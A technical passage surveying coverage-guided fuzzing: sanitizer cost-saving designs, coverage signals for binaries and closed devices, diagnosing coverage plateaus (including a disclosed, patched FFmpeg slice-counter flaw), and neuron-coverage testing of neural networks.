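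One remedy is to make the sanitizer start faster. In *Efficient Greybox Fuzzing to Detect Memory Errors*, Ba and Duck (2022) redesigned the memory check so that it needs no separate table. In their tests, this design slowed fuzzing by a factor of 1.14 to 1.27, compared with 2.36 for AddressSanitizer.

SAND leaves the sanitizers unchanged and uses them less often. On average, only 1.3% of the inputs in Kong and colleagues' tests triggered a bug, so most checks found nothing. SAND first runs each input on a build without sanitizers and records the set of edges it takes, ignoring their order and hit counts. If no earlier input took exactly that set, SAND runs the input again on the sanitized builds. About 2% of inputs needed this second run.

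This rule differs from AFL's novelty rule in that the fuzzer checks a file that combines familiar edges in a new way, even though AFL++ wouldn't add it to the corpus. According to Kong and colleagues' documentation for the version of SAND built into AFL++, checking only inputs that increase coverage misses about 15% of bugs.

SAND's lead over the address and undefined-behaviour sanitizers comes largely from covering more types of error in one session. Of its 154 bugs, 45 were uses of uninitialized memory, which the other two sanitizers don't check for. Excluding those, SAND found 109 bugs, not far above the other two sanitizers' 102. Without SAND, testers would need a separate session with MemorySanitizer, because it can't share a build with AddressSanitizer. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* uses the same approach because its coverage recorder and its GPU sanitizer conflict.

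Selecting inputs by their edges can also hide a bug. In the picture parser, every row of two or more pixels takes the same set of edges. If SAND has already checked a harmless row of 20 pixels, it won't check the row of 65, and the overrun will go unnoticed unless it crashes the ordinary build or changes the program's path. Kong and colleagues saw a milder case in mujs, a JavaScript interpreter. One bug could occur on a set of edges that harmless inputs also took, so SAND didn't find it in every run, while AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer together found it every time. Across all ten runs, though, SAND found every bug the other methods found, and the final version of Kong and colleagues' paper, from 2025, also reports no missed bugs. For testers who want more certainty, AFL++ has a stricter setting that checks four to ten times as many inputs.

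CombiSan instead combines the three kinds of check in one build. It stores two bits for each byte of program memory, recording whether the byte is accessible and whether it has a value. Fuzzing with CombiSan was 4.7 times slower than without sanitizers, compared with 7.9 times for separate sessions with the existing tools. The 7.9 figure is far below the 46 times that Kong and colleagues measured for MemorySanitizer alone, so the slowdown evidently depends heavily on how the tester runs the program.

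CombiSan also waits until the end of most runs to handle the errors it finds. Ordinary sanitizers usually stop at the first error, which can hide a more serious one later in the same run. CombiSan's developers found 81 new bugs in ten programs that OSS-Fuzz tests every day without MemorySanitizer, and 38 of them were uses of uninitialised memory. OSS-Fuzz may already have run some of the faulty code without an oracle that could recognise these errors.

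### Errors that sanitizers miss

AddressSanitizer puts guard zones around whole objects, so it can miss an overflow inside one. Suppose the picture parser keeps its 64-place store and the colour settings in a single record. The 65th pixel would overwrite the first colour setting, but the address still belongs to the record, so its shadow byte marks it as valid.

Programs that manage their own memory can cause the same problem on a larger scale. PHP, for example, requests large blocks from the system and divides them up itself, so AddressSanitizer may be unable to identify the boundaries between the pieces. The Fuzzing Project's *PHP EXIF parser out of bounds reads* recommends switching off PHP's allocator during fuzzing. Böck had expected similar trouble with OpenSSL, but AddressSanitizer found Heartbleed with OpenSSL's own memory management switched on.

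A program can also calculate a wrong answer without breaking any rule of the language. Böck's slides describe such errors in the arithmetic behind encryption, where a single wrong result can reveal a private key. To detect them, the tester gives the same calculation to two independent implementations and makes the program stop if the results differ. The tester does not need to know the right answer, but the comparison misses any mistake that both implementations share. Böck lists bugs found this way in OpenSSL and several other cryptography libraries.

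Other failures break a rule specific to the application. A web server that sends a visitor a private file may have read its memory correctly and made only valid requests to the operating system. *SEMSAN* (Sanft and Toffalini, 2026) gives further examples, such as programs that let an attacker run commands or write files anywhere. The paper's tool monitors a program's requests to the operating system and checks them against rules that an analyst has written. For the web server, a rule might forbid opening any file outside the public folder. The fuzzer could then look for violations without understanding the server, but the analyst has to know which files are meant to be public.

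## Getting a signal without source code

Most of the instrumentation described so far comes from a compiler, which needs the program's source code. Vendors often ship only a binary, the file of machine instructions, and testers can't copy even that from some devices. The ways to get a signal then depend on whether the tester has the binary, a connection to the processor, or only the device.

### Running the binary in an emulator

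AFL's QEMU mode needs only the program's binary. The emulator QEMU translates the binary one basic block at a time into instructions for the tester's machine, so AFL can add its recording step to each block. Without a compiler to assign random numbers, AFL calculates each block's number from its address in memory, then uses the coverage map as before.

Translating a block takes time, and each new copy of the process would have to repeat the work. The emulator therefore reports every new block to the fork server, which stores a translation for later copies to inherit. AFL++'s technical notes report a remaining slowdown of 2 to 5 times.

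QEMU mode can run a program built for an ARM phone chip on an ordinary PC. But it relies on Linux to handle the program's requests to the operating system, so it can't run a device's complete software, including its operating system. *FuzzBox* emulates the whole machine instead. When the software calls a function that the tester has chosen, such as one that sends messages, FuzzBox pauses the machine and replaces the function's data with a fuzzer input. Timers can make unrelated code run at unpredictable moments, so FuzzBox first repeats some unchanged inputs and lists the stray blocks and edges to ignore.

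FuzzBox's developers tested it on six versions of three small parsers, running on a separation system for security-critical industrial equipment. With coverage guidance, FuzzBox reached an average of 57% more edges than a blind fuzzer, ranging from 1.5% fewer to 128% more. Speed may explain part of the gain, because FuzzBox also processed about twice as many inputs per second. The blind fuzzer was slower because it had to wait for replies to notice a crash. The comparisons also varied in length from 6 seconds to more than three hours. Emulation also requires someone to model the device's hardware, and the developers had to add support for this board to QEMU.

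### Rewriting the binary

A tester can also instrument the binary itself. DynamoRIO and PIN do this while the program runs. They work on many kinds of binary but are extremely slow, and AFL++'s *Fuzzing binary-only targets* recommends them only when everything else fails.

Static rewriting changes the binary once, before fuzzing starts. Every inserted instruction moves the code after it, so the rewriter has to correct all the addresses that refer to the moved code. If it misses one, the program may jump to the wrong place. According to AFL++'s guide, binaries rewritten with one such tool, Dyninst, crash more often than not.

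RetroWrite, another static rewriter, accepts only binaries that make this job easier. On ordinary PC processors, the binary must be able to run at any memory address and must still contain its symbols, the names of its functions and variables. It also can't use C++ exceptions, which handle errors. Vendors often remove the symbols before releasing a program, and RetroWrite can't rewrite those programs.

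ZAFL, which Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues present in *Breaking Through Binaries*, has fewer restrictions. It places the recording code directly inside each block, whereas Dyninst makes the program jump to separate code and back. It also saves only the processor registers whose values the program still needs. Programs took 27% longer to run with ZAFL, about the same as with a compiler's instrumentation. AFL found 26% to 96% more unique crashes with ZAFL than with Dyninst, and 37% to 131% more than with QEMU mode. The researchers instrumented 56 binaries with ZAFL, 23 of them closed-source.

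### Branch traces from the processor

Many Intel processors can record a program's jumps themselves, through a feature called Intel Processor Trace, or Intel PT. The tester doesn't have to change the binary. As the program runs, the processor writes a compressed log to memory:

- For a conditional jump, it writes one bit, which shows whether the program took the jump.
- For a jump whose destination the program computes as it runs, it writes the destination address.
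- For a jump with a fixed destination, it writes nothing, because the binary already shows where the jump leads.

Suppose the picture parser jumps whenever a letter matches, the row length is above zero, or the row has pixels left. A valid file with a three-pixel row then produces the bits 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The first two bits come from the matching letters, the third from the row length, and the next two from block D jumping back to itself. The final 0 marks the end of the row. The file "Pello" produces only 1, 0.

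These bits contain no addresses, and the same bits would describe different edges in another program, so a decoder needs a copy of the binary. It starts at block A, reads the instructions up to the first conditional jump, uses the first bit to find the next block, and continues until it runs out of bits. The fuzzer can then pair each block address with the next and mark the pairs in a coverage map, as Black Hat's *What The Fuzz* (2019) illustrates.

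The log is fast to record but slow to decode. Trail of Bits' *Un-bee-lievable Performance* (2021) reports that Intel's reference decoder spent over 85% of its processor time working out the program's instructions. Since a fuzzer runs the same code millions of times, a decoder can avoid much of this work by storing where each jump leads.

Hardware tracing is especially useful for kernels, the central part of an operating system. A kernel crash takes down the whole machine, including any fuzzer running on it. *kAFL* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2017) therefore runs the target system in a virtual machine and the fuzzer outside it. karthikbhata97's notes on *kAFL* describe its parts. A modified version of KVM, the Linux component that runs virtual machines, collects the Intel PT log, using filters to limit it to the relevant code. A modified QEMU decodes the log for the fuzzer. A small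 agent inside the virtual machine receives each input and passes it to the kernel.

Only the agent has to be written for a particular operating system. kAFL ran up to 17,000 inputs per second on a laptop and found flaws in file-system drivers for Linux, macOS and Windows.

Intel PT has limits besides the time its traces take to decode. AFL++'s *Nyx mode*, which fuzzes whole systems from saved snapshots, uses Intel PT for binaries but needs a sixth-generation or later Intel processor and a special Linux kernel. Intel PT also records execution without changing the program, so it can't split a four-byte comparison into four separate tests, as laf-intel does. AFL++ includes a tracer for ARM's equivalent feature, but the tracer can handle only one process at a time.

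Published speeds for all these methods disagree widely. The table gives the time per run as a multiple of the time without instrumentation, converted from the percentages in each source:

| Method | Nagy and colleagues | AFL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 1.2–1.3 | |
| ZAFL | 1.3 | Slightly slower than a compiler |
| RetroWrite | 1.2–1.6 | Close to a compiler |
| Intel PT | 1.2–1.5 | 3–10 |
| Dyninst | Over 6 | 1.2–1.5 |
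| QEMU mode | Over 7 | 2 |
| DynamoRIO | Over 11 | 50–100 |
| PIN | Over 100 | 200 |

Nagy and colleagues rank Intel PT far ahead of Dyninst, while AFL++'s estimates put Dyninst ahead. AFL++ lists no programs or settings for its estimates, but notes that Intel PT results vary by implementation. It lists the fuzzer honggfuzz, which supports Intel PT, at just 6% performance. A tester choosing between these methods should time them on the actual target.

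### Tracing only the inputs that reach new code

Nagy and Hicks (2018), in *Full-speed Fuzzing*, reduced this overhead in a different way. In one-hour tests on eight programs, they found that AFL spent more than 90% of its time running inputs and recording their coverage. It then discarded the coverage of every input that reached nothing new, which was all but about 1 in 16,000 with compile-time instrumentation and 1 in 4,000 in QEMU mode.

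Their tool, UnTracer, makes two copies of the program. The first has a breakpoint, an instruction that interrupts the program, at the start of every block. The second records coverage in the usual way. UnTracer handles each input as follows:

1. Run the input on the first copy.
2. If the input hits no breakpoint, discard it, because it has reached no new block.
3. If it hits one, run the input again on the second copy to find every block it reaches.
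4. Remove the breakpoints from those blocks in the first copy, and keep the input as a seed.

Over time, the first copy becomes almost identical to the original program, so nearly every input runs at full speed. Suppose a plain run takes 1 millisecond and a run with coverage recording takes 6. An input that hits a breakpoint takes about twice as long as a recorded run, or 12 milliseconds. If this happens once in 10,000 inputs, the average is 1.001 milliseconds per input. Recording every run would be faster only if nearly half of all inputs reached new code. Nagy and Hicks calculated a similar limit of 50% when comparing against Dyninst and QEMU mode, and 2% against AFL's faster compile-time instrumentation.

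To compare the tools fairly, they saved the inputs from five 24-hour fuzzing sessions per program and replayed the same inputs with each tool. UnTracer's average overhead was below 1% after an hour's worth of inputs:

| Tool | Average overhead over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| UnTracer | 0.3% |
| AFL-Clang (compile-time instrumentation) | 36% |
| AFL-Dyninst | 518% |
| AFL-QEMU | 612% |

One of the eight programs, the audio converter sfconvert, makes the slower tools look better than they are. About 11% of its inputs ran until the half-second time limit, so all the tools took almost equally long. Without sfconvert, the averages would be about 590% for Dyninst and 700% for QEMU mode.

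The replay measures speed, not bugs or coverage. Nagy and Hicks also built UnTracer into QSYM, a fuzzer that adds white-box analysis, and ran it on seven of the programs. With UnTracer, QSYM completed 79% more runs in 24 hours than with compile-time instrumentation, and about seven times as many as with QEMU mode. The UnTracer prototype still partly depended on the build process, because they used AFL's assembly-time instrumentation to add the fork server to the first copy.

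UnTracer gains speed by registering only new blocks, not new edges. Suppose an ordinary picture has already made the parser run blocks A to E. If a file with a row length of zero then makes the parser jump straight from C to E, that edge is new, but the parser hits no breakpoint, so UnTracer discards the file. A rewriter can fix this by placing an empty block with its own breakpoint on that edge, much as compilers add empty blocks for edge coverage. Nagy and Hicks expected little loss of speed from this, since inputs with new coverage would still be extremely rare.

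Hit counts are harder to recover because UnTracer removes a breakpoint after its first use. Once the parser has processed a one-pixel picture, longer rows trigger no new breakpoints, so the fuzzer can't save the progressively longer rows that would lead it to the overrun. Adding a counter to each loop, with a separate breakpoint for each range of hit counts, could fix this but would slow every run slightly. AFL found more bugs without hit counts on some programs, so losing them won't always matter.

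### Reading a chip from outside

Many chips have a debug port, which engineers use to stop the processor and inspect it. A fuzzer can set breakpoints through this port without changing the software. A small chip usually supports only a few breakpoints at once, so the fuzzer has to keep moving them. *FuzzBox* lists two tools that get feedback from debugging hardware, GDBFuzz and μAFL. Both depend on features that many industrial boards lack, and manufacturers can lock the port to protect their code.

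Even a locked chip gives off electromagnetic radiation that varies with the instructions it runs. *Fuzz'EMup* records this radiation with a small probe held over the chip. It first looks for the frequency at which the radiation differs most between a busy chip and an idle one, which was about 15 megahertz in one example. A small computer then sends each input to the device and starts the recording at the same moment.

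Two runs along the same path never take exactly the same time, so Fuzz'EMup can't compare their recordings point by point. Instead, it stretches and compresses one recording to fit the other as closely as possible. If the runs followed the same path, one recording stays ahead of the other by a nearly constant amount. If one run went through an extra loop, this gap starts to change and keeps changing, and Fuzz'EMup treats the start of the change as the point where the paths separated. It groups earlier recordings in a tree according to when they separated, so it compares each new recording with only a few others. An input whose recording fits no existing group becomes a seed.

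The developers tested four open-source programs on one type of board and ran the same inputs in an emulator to count the instructions they reached. The fuzzer never used these counts. The last two columns show how many inputs each version needed to match the blind fuzzer's final total:

| Program | Instructions reached, blind | Instructions reached, guided | Inputs needed, blind | Inputs needed, guided |
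|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-tool controller | 3,701 | 4,682 | 709 | 146 |
| Soldering station | 6,839 | 6,995 | 164 | 110 |
| GPS receiver | 3,693 | 3,733 | 566 | 171 |
| Motor controller | 6,063 | 6,126 | 39 | 21 |

The guided fuzzer reached 27% more instructions on the machine-tool controller, but only 1% to 2% more on the other three programs. The paper doesn't report how often the developers repeated each test, so the small differences could be due to chance. The developers also used the emulator to run the inputs that Fuzz'EMup had discarded as familiar. None reached code that the saved inputs had missed, which is better evidence for the signal. This check wouldn't be possible on a truly closed device.

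### Coverage from the program at the other end

*CovFUZZ* (Siroš, Singelée and Preneel, 2024) tests how phones and modems connect to a 4G or 5G network. An open-source base station sends the usual messages, and the fuzzer changes some of their fields on the way. The fuzzer uses the base station's code coverage as its signal and takes none from the tested device. This can work because the base station responds to the device's replies, so an unusual reply may make it run new code. When new code runs, the fuzzer raises the probability of changing the same fields again; otherwise, it lowers that probability.

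To find out how well this stand-in works, Siroš and colleagues used open-source programs on both sides of a 4G connection and withheld the target's coverage from the fuzzer. They ran each version 20 times, with 2,000 connection attempts per run. The table shows the gain in the target's coverage over random fuzzing:

| Target | Guided by the target's own coverage | Guided by the other program's coverage |
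|---|---|---|
| Phone software | 47.6% | 23.9% |
| Base station | 11.9% | 11.3% |

The stand-in provided half the benefit of real coverage in one direction and nearly all of it in the other. But the percentages measure only coverage beyond what 2,000 ordinary connections reach. If those connections reached 10,000 edges and random fuzzing reached 11,000, a gain of 23.9% would bring the total to 11,239, about 2% more than random fuzzing. The researchers also chose the best settings for each fuzzer using the target's true coverage, which a tester can't measure on a closed device. This may have favoured the guided fuzzer, which had an additional setting to tune.

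A stand-in signal can be wrong quite often and still be useful. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs makes a closed device run new code. If the signal responds to half of these inputs and to 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it will pick out about 150 of 100,000 inputs, and 50 of those will run new code. That is one in three, compared with 1 in 1,000 for random inputs. If the signal responds to 1 in 10 of the rest, it will pick out about 10,000 inputs, of which only 1 in 200 will run new code. That is still five times the rate for random inputs, but the fuzzer would spend most of its effort on inputs that run nothing new. The signal also misses new behaviour that doesn't affect the device's replies, and CovFUZZ would then lower the probability of changing the fields that caused that behaviour.

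Siroš and colleagues also tested 12 commercial devices, using the base station's coverage as the signal, and crashed ten of them. All ten crashed when the fuzzer changed the same field in the message that sets up a 4G connection. Random changes to single fields might well have found that bug too, but the researchers didn't run the random fuzzer on these devices for comparison.

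## Reading coverage once new findings stop

Whichever signal a fuzzer uses, new seeds eventually become rare. In a 2023 competition, most fuzzers stopped gaining coverage on the image library LibPNG within 14 hours (Gao, Pham and colleagues, *Beyond the Coverage Plateau*, 2023). The tester must then decide whether to stop, repair something or keep going.

A coverage curve can look flat while coverage is still growing. Shirai and colleagues cite a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the running time added about the same amount of coverage. At that rate, a fuzzer that gained 100 edges in its second hour would gain about 100 between hours 12 and 24, which hardly shows on an ordinary graph. Plotting coverage against the logarithm of time makes this growth visible.

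### Why coverage stops growing

If coverage has really stopped growing, there are several possible causes, and each needs a different response:

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instrumentation or measurement | Run two files that must take different routes | Both leave the same record |
| A corpus that holds the search back | Restart from the original seeds | The new run reaches code the old one missed |
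| A poor harness | Follow the input's bytes to the condition that blocks the search | No byte affects the condition |
| A condition the mutations can't satisfy | Do the same, and log the values being compared | Input bytes affect the condition, but the required value never appears |
| No reachable code left | Read the code that has never run | No input and no permitted sequence of calls leads there |

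The measurement is worth checking first because the other checks rely on it. For the picture parser, "hello" and "Pello" should leave different records. Shirai and colleagues cite research that found that instrumentation errors were common in grey-box fuzzers and that fixing them led to more paths and more bugs. The reporting can also fail. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the Unix tool Sudo whose reported corpus fell from about 12,000 files to 21. In cases like this, the measurement ran out of time or memory, and OSS-Fuzz ignored the error and reported a partial result as complete.

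The corpus can limit the search because the novelty rule may discard a file that would have been a better starting point than the one already saved. Schiller (2026) calls this input shadowing and found that periodically restarting the fuzzer improved both exploration and bug discovery.

A poor harness may block coverage more often than a difficult input does. *InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) examined the largest blockers in LibPNG and in iGraph, a library for analysing networks. Of 34 blockers, 21 did not depend on the input, including all 12 in LibPNG, which OSS-Fuzz had been testing for more than six years. For example, more fuzzing could not have reached LibPNG's code for unknown sections of a PNG file, because the harness never called the function that tells the library to keep them. Removing ten blockers from LibPNG raised its coverage from 39.29% to 51.67%. Two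 libraries are a small sample, though, and the analysis covered only the blockers that a reporting tool ranked highest.

Testers can identify such blockers with taint tracking, which labels the input's bytes and follows the labels through the program's calculations. If no label reaches the blocking condition, the tester should change the harness. Taint tracking can lose labels or spread them too widely, so it's still worth reading the code.

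If labels do reach the condition, the mutations may be unable to satisfy it. The *InsightQL* paper gives an example based on a real LibPNG bug, where the program multiplies three fields of an image and fails only if the product is 4,294,967,295. Comparison feedback may help with a condition like this. *TEPHRA* tested 31 fuzzers on 26 kinds of generated obstacle, and every fuzzer struggled with some of them, such as conditions on fractional numbers and text strings. In the image program ImageMagick, two nested comparisons of fractional numbers stop every fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz uses. No fuzzer can be expected to forge a cryptographic checksum, so the tester has to handle such checks by hand, for example by switching them off in the test build.

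It is hardest to confirm that no reachable code is left to cover. Shirai and colleagues cite a finding that static analysis tends to overestimate or underestimate how much code a fuzzer can reach. Some code is unreachable, such as two error-handling placeholders in iGraph that no caller uses. But a flat curve alone is weak evidence that the rest of the unvisited code is also unreachable.

### Running a line is not testing it

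Four files are enough to reach 100% coverage of the picture parser's eight edges: "hello", "Pello", a valid file with a row length of zero, and a valid file with a row of two pixels. But none of these files has a row long enough to overrun the store.

Other faults occur only after a particular sequence of events. *From Coverage to Causes* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) describes a short program that corrupts memory in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. A function calls itself so many times that the engine switches to a faster compiled version while the function is still running. A bug then leaves a value of the wrong type in memory, and the engine crashes when it later reorganises that memory. If a fuzzer has already covered the same code with far fewer calls, its coverage doesn't increase as it gets closer to the long sequence that causes the crash.

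### The FFmpeg flaw

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that most video services use. Anthropic said that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice is a run of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the border between two blocks, it sometimes has to check whether both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with the slice number for every block position. Each entry has 16 bits and can hold numbers up to 65,535, but the slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't stop it from exceeding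 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice here yet".

An attacker can exploit the mismatch as follows:

1. The attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices. FFmpeg counts from zero, so the last slice is number 65,535.
2. For a block in that slice, FFmpeg looks up the position to the left, which lies outside the picture and still holds the initial value of 65,535.
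3. The two numbers match, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as a real block in the same slice.
4. FFmpeg writes a few bytes outside the memory it is allowed to use and crashes.

Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the comparison normally gives the right answer. Coverage did not reward adding slices to a frame, because a frame with 2,000 slices can run the same code as one with 1,000. AFL also tracks hit counts, but its highest range starts at 128, so they offer no steady reward for the remaining 65,000 or so slices. The required file is also large, while AFL favours short ones. A tester could have told the fuzzer to maximise the slice counter, as IJON allows, but would first have had to suspect that the counter mattered.

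The missing reward mattered more here than a missing oracle, since the faulty write crashes the program and AddressSanitizer can detect writes of this kind. If every input reaches a line, a fuzzer doing 1,000 runs a second will execute that line five million times in less than an hour and a half. The execution count also doesn't show how many different slice numbers the line handled.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, but FFmpeg's developers thanked the company for working patches. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and expect it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They trace it to 2003, when the code first used this marker value, and say a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability.

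### How well coverage tracks bugs

*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) compared ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer reached and the number of bugs it found. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage agreed only moderately with the ranking by bugs. For one-day runs the agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

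These results are compatible. Suppose fuzzers A and B both find more bugs as they reach more code. A covers 1,000 edges and finds five bugs, while B covers 1,100 edges and finds three. Coverage and bug count rise together within each run, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage puts B first even though A found more bugs.

The study of OSS-Fuzz by Shirai and colleagues shows a similar link in everyday use. They compared how coverage changed in sessions that found a bug and sessions that didn't:

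| Change in coverage | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

If 2% of all sessions find a bug, these shares imply that about 5% of sessions with rising coverage find one, compared with 3% when coverage falls and 0.7% when it stays the same. Sessions with unchanged coverage still account for one in five of those that find a bug. The figures don't show that higher coverage causes bugs to appear, because developers keep changing the code between sessions, and a large change can both introduce bugs and move coverage in either direction.

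Fuzzing also keeps finding bugs long after the first few sessions. It found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The share dropped below 5% by the 26th session, but then settled around a median of 2.19%, even after thousands of sessions.

Trends in the coverage percentage also need careful interpretation. Median coverage across all projects rose with the number of sessions (correlation 0.962), but the median correlation within individual projects was 0.006. For the encryption library Mbed TLS it was −0.99, because the library kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer ran stayed nearly constant. The rise across projects may be partly due to a changing mix of projects, since only those that had been in OSS-Fuzz long enough reached the later sessions.

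Ganguly and Menzies argue that coverage is a poor guide for fuzzing JavaScript engines. They took 160 programs known to trigger vulnerabilities and about 3,000 harmless ones, and kept a program only if it added coverage. On average over ten rounds, this rule kept about 22% of the dangerous programs and nearly half of the harmless ones (1,400). The experiment is harsher on coverage than real fuzzing would be, since a fuzzer would save any input that crashed the engine, even if it added no coverage. But it does show that new coverage is a bad way to recognise dangerous inputs, which matters when the fuzzer chooses what to mutate next.

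Their alternative is a model that learns from past V8 bugs which features of a program and its execution suggest danger. More than 85% of the inputs it flagged were dangerous, and it flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless inputs. However, a model trained on old bugs may favour new bugs that resemble them, and most of the evidence comes from historical data.

### When coverage becomes the goal

Google pays rewards to OSS-Fuzz projects whose harnesses cover more than half of their code or raise coverage by at least 10%. This encourages people to write harnesses, but a project can meet either threshold without being well tested. Görz and colleagues give the example of a program whose integrity check rejects every mutated file, but whose seeds already cover 80% of the code. The coverage report looks good, although the fuzzer achieves nothing beyond replaying the seeds. A very small corpus is a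 warning sign, so Görz and colleagues added corpus size to the reports that OSS-Fuzz developers see.

The percentage can also fall when testing improves. Compilers remove code that a harness can never call, and OSS-Fuzz leaves that code out of the total. If a developer extends the harness to call a new part of the library, the total grows, and the percentage drops unless the fuzzer quickly reaches a similar share of the new code. In one extreme case, a 255-line project lost 93% of its coverage when the report began to include 42,000 lines from outside libraries.

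Görz and colleagues compared the week before each of about 6,400 harness updates with the week after. Coverage barely changed on average, but the number of bugs found per changed line of code rose significantly. A developer looking only at coverage would have concluded that the updates were hardly worth the effort.

A stable coverage percentage can be just as misleading if nobody checks what it is based on. Fuzzing of the network tool curl was ineffective for about a year from late 2022 because OpenSSL, which some of its harnesses needed, no longer built. Other harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail. A 2024 security review noted that the developers had lost much of their fuzzing coverage "without even noticing".

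### What a tester can report

When a fuzzer has found nothing new for a long time, a tester can accurately report which version of the program it tested, with which harnesses, seeds and sanitizers, and for how many runs. The report should give the covered lines as both a number and a percentage, list the important functions that never ran, and explain what blocked them, if known. It should also state when the fuzzer last reached new code and when it last found a distinct bug. These results don't show that the covered code is free of bugs.

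Statistics can put an upper limit on the remaining risk, but only for inputs like those already tried. If a billion inputs drawn at random in the same way cause no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a billion such inputs would cause one. But a grey-box fuzzer keeps changing how it produces inputs, and Shirai and colleagues cite work showing that existing estimates significantly understate the risk that remains after grey-box fuzzing. Attackers don't draw inputs at random either, and can deliberately build the one frame with 65,536 slices.

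For code that handles sizes and counters, the tester can add the range of values seen during the runs to the coverage report. For example, if the highest slice number in any FFmpeg test had been 40, a report listing 40 beside the table's limit of 65,535 would have revealed an untested case that a count of how often the line ran could not.

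## Fuzzing neural networks with activation coverage

A coverage-guided fuzzer finds almost no new edges in a neural network. To classify an image, each layer of the network multiplies its input by weights fixed in training, applies a simple function to each result and passes the results to the next layer. Few branches in this code depend on the image's content. Photographs of a cat and a truck therefore take nearly the same edges, and AFL would probably discard the second because it adds no new coverage. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) concluded that AFL might miss a network's interesting behaviour for this reason. From 2017 onwards, researchers tried recording activations instead of edges.

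### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units (also called neurons) whose activation passes a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

Suppose a network has four units, the threshold is 0.5, and the tester runs three images:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
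| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 75% |

A fuzzer that applies the novelty rule to this signal keeps the first and third images and discards the second. With a threshold of 0.25, it would keep all three and report 100% coverage. With 0.75, it would keep the first two and report 50%. Coverage in real networks can be just as sensitive to the threshold. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, measured coverage in a network that finds people in crowds. The same test images covered 65% of its units at a threshold of 0.25, 56% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.75.

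DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and treats any disagreement between them as a sign that at least one is wrong, much as testers compare two encryption libraries. It alters an image so that the networks disagree and more units pass the threshold. It finds these alterations using gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the activations and the output.

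Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage is a much better measure of a test's thoroughness than code coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. But Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random MNIST images covered nearly 100% of the neurons in another classifier. Once coverage reaches 100%, it can't distinguish one new input from another. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after neuron coverage had reached 100%.

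### DeepGauge and DeepHunter

DeepGauge, which Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, offered criteria that are harder to exhaust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives their definitions. Most of them start from the range of activations that each unit showed on the training data. If a unit ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, they work as follows:

- **k-multisection coverage** divides the range into k equal sections and counts those that the tests reach. With three sections, activations of 0.3 and 0.7 cover two of them.
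- **Boundary coverage** counts activations outside the range, with one region below 0.2 and another above 0.8.
- **Strong activation coverage** counts only the region above 0.8.
- **Top-k coverage** ignores the range and counts units that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is a fuzzer that uses these four criteria, plain neuron coverage, and a "bottom-k" criterion for the least active units. It also splits activations into ranges, an idea borrowed from AFL's hit-count ranges, so that it doesn't save an image for every tiny difference. It processes images in batches and saves a batch if it adds coverage.

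The oracle relies on changes that shouldn't matter to a person. DeepHunter shifts, rotates, scales or shears an image at most once, and can repeatedly change its brightness, contrast, blur or noise within limits. If the network classified the original correctly but gives the altered image a different label, DeepHunter records an error. The researchers ran it for 24 hours with each criterion on seven image classifiers. The coverage figures are averages over the seven networks, and the errors are totals:

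| Criterion | Coverage at start | Coverage at end | Images causing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 28.3% | 33.9% | 19,500 |
| k-multisection | 28.8% | 75.8% | 34,600 |
| Boundary | 0.4% | 10.8% | 49,000 |
| Strong activation | 0.2% | 12.3% | 49,400 |
| Top-k | 41.4% | 45.6% | 49,500 |
| Bottom-k | 28.2% | 32.2% | 54,200 |

The choice of criterion clearly mattered, but a large rise in coverage did not necessarily mean many errors. Bottom-k coverage led to the most errors even though it rose by only four points. The 2018 paper compares DeepHunter's images only with the starting images and includes no random-search baseline, so it doesn't show that any of these signals works better than blind fuzzing.

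With plain neuron coverage, DeepHunter found no errors on a network called ResNet-20. New batches soon stopped adding coverage, so the fuzzer discarded them and kept making single changes to the batches it already had. According to Xie and colleagues, a single change was rarely enough to cause an error. The other criteria may have done better partly because they saved more batches, which let changes accumulate. A fuzzer that saved batches at random could have accumulated changes too, which suggests why the comparison needs one.

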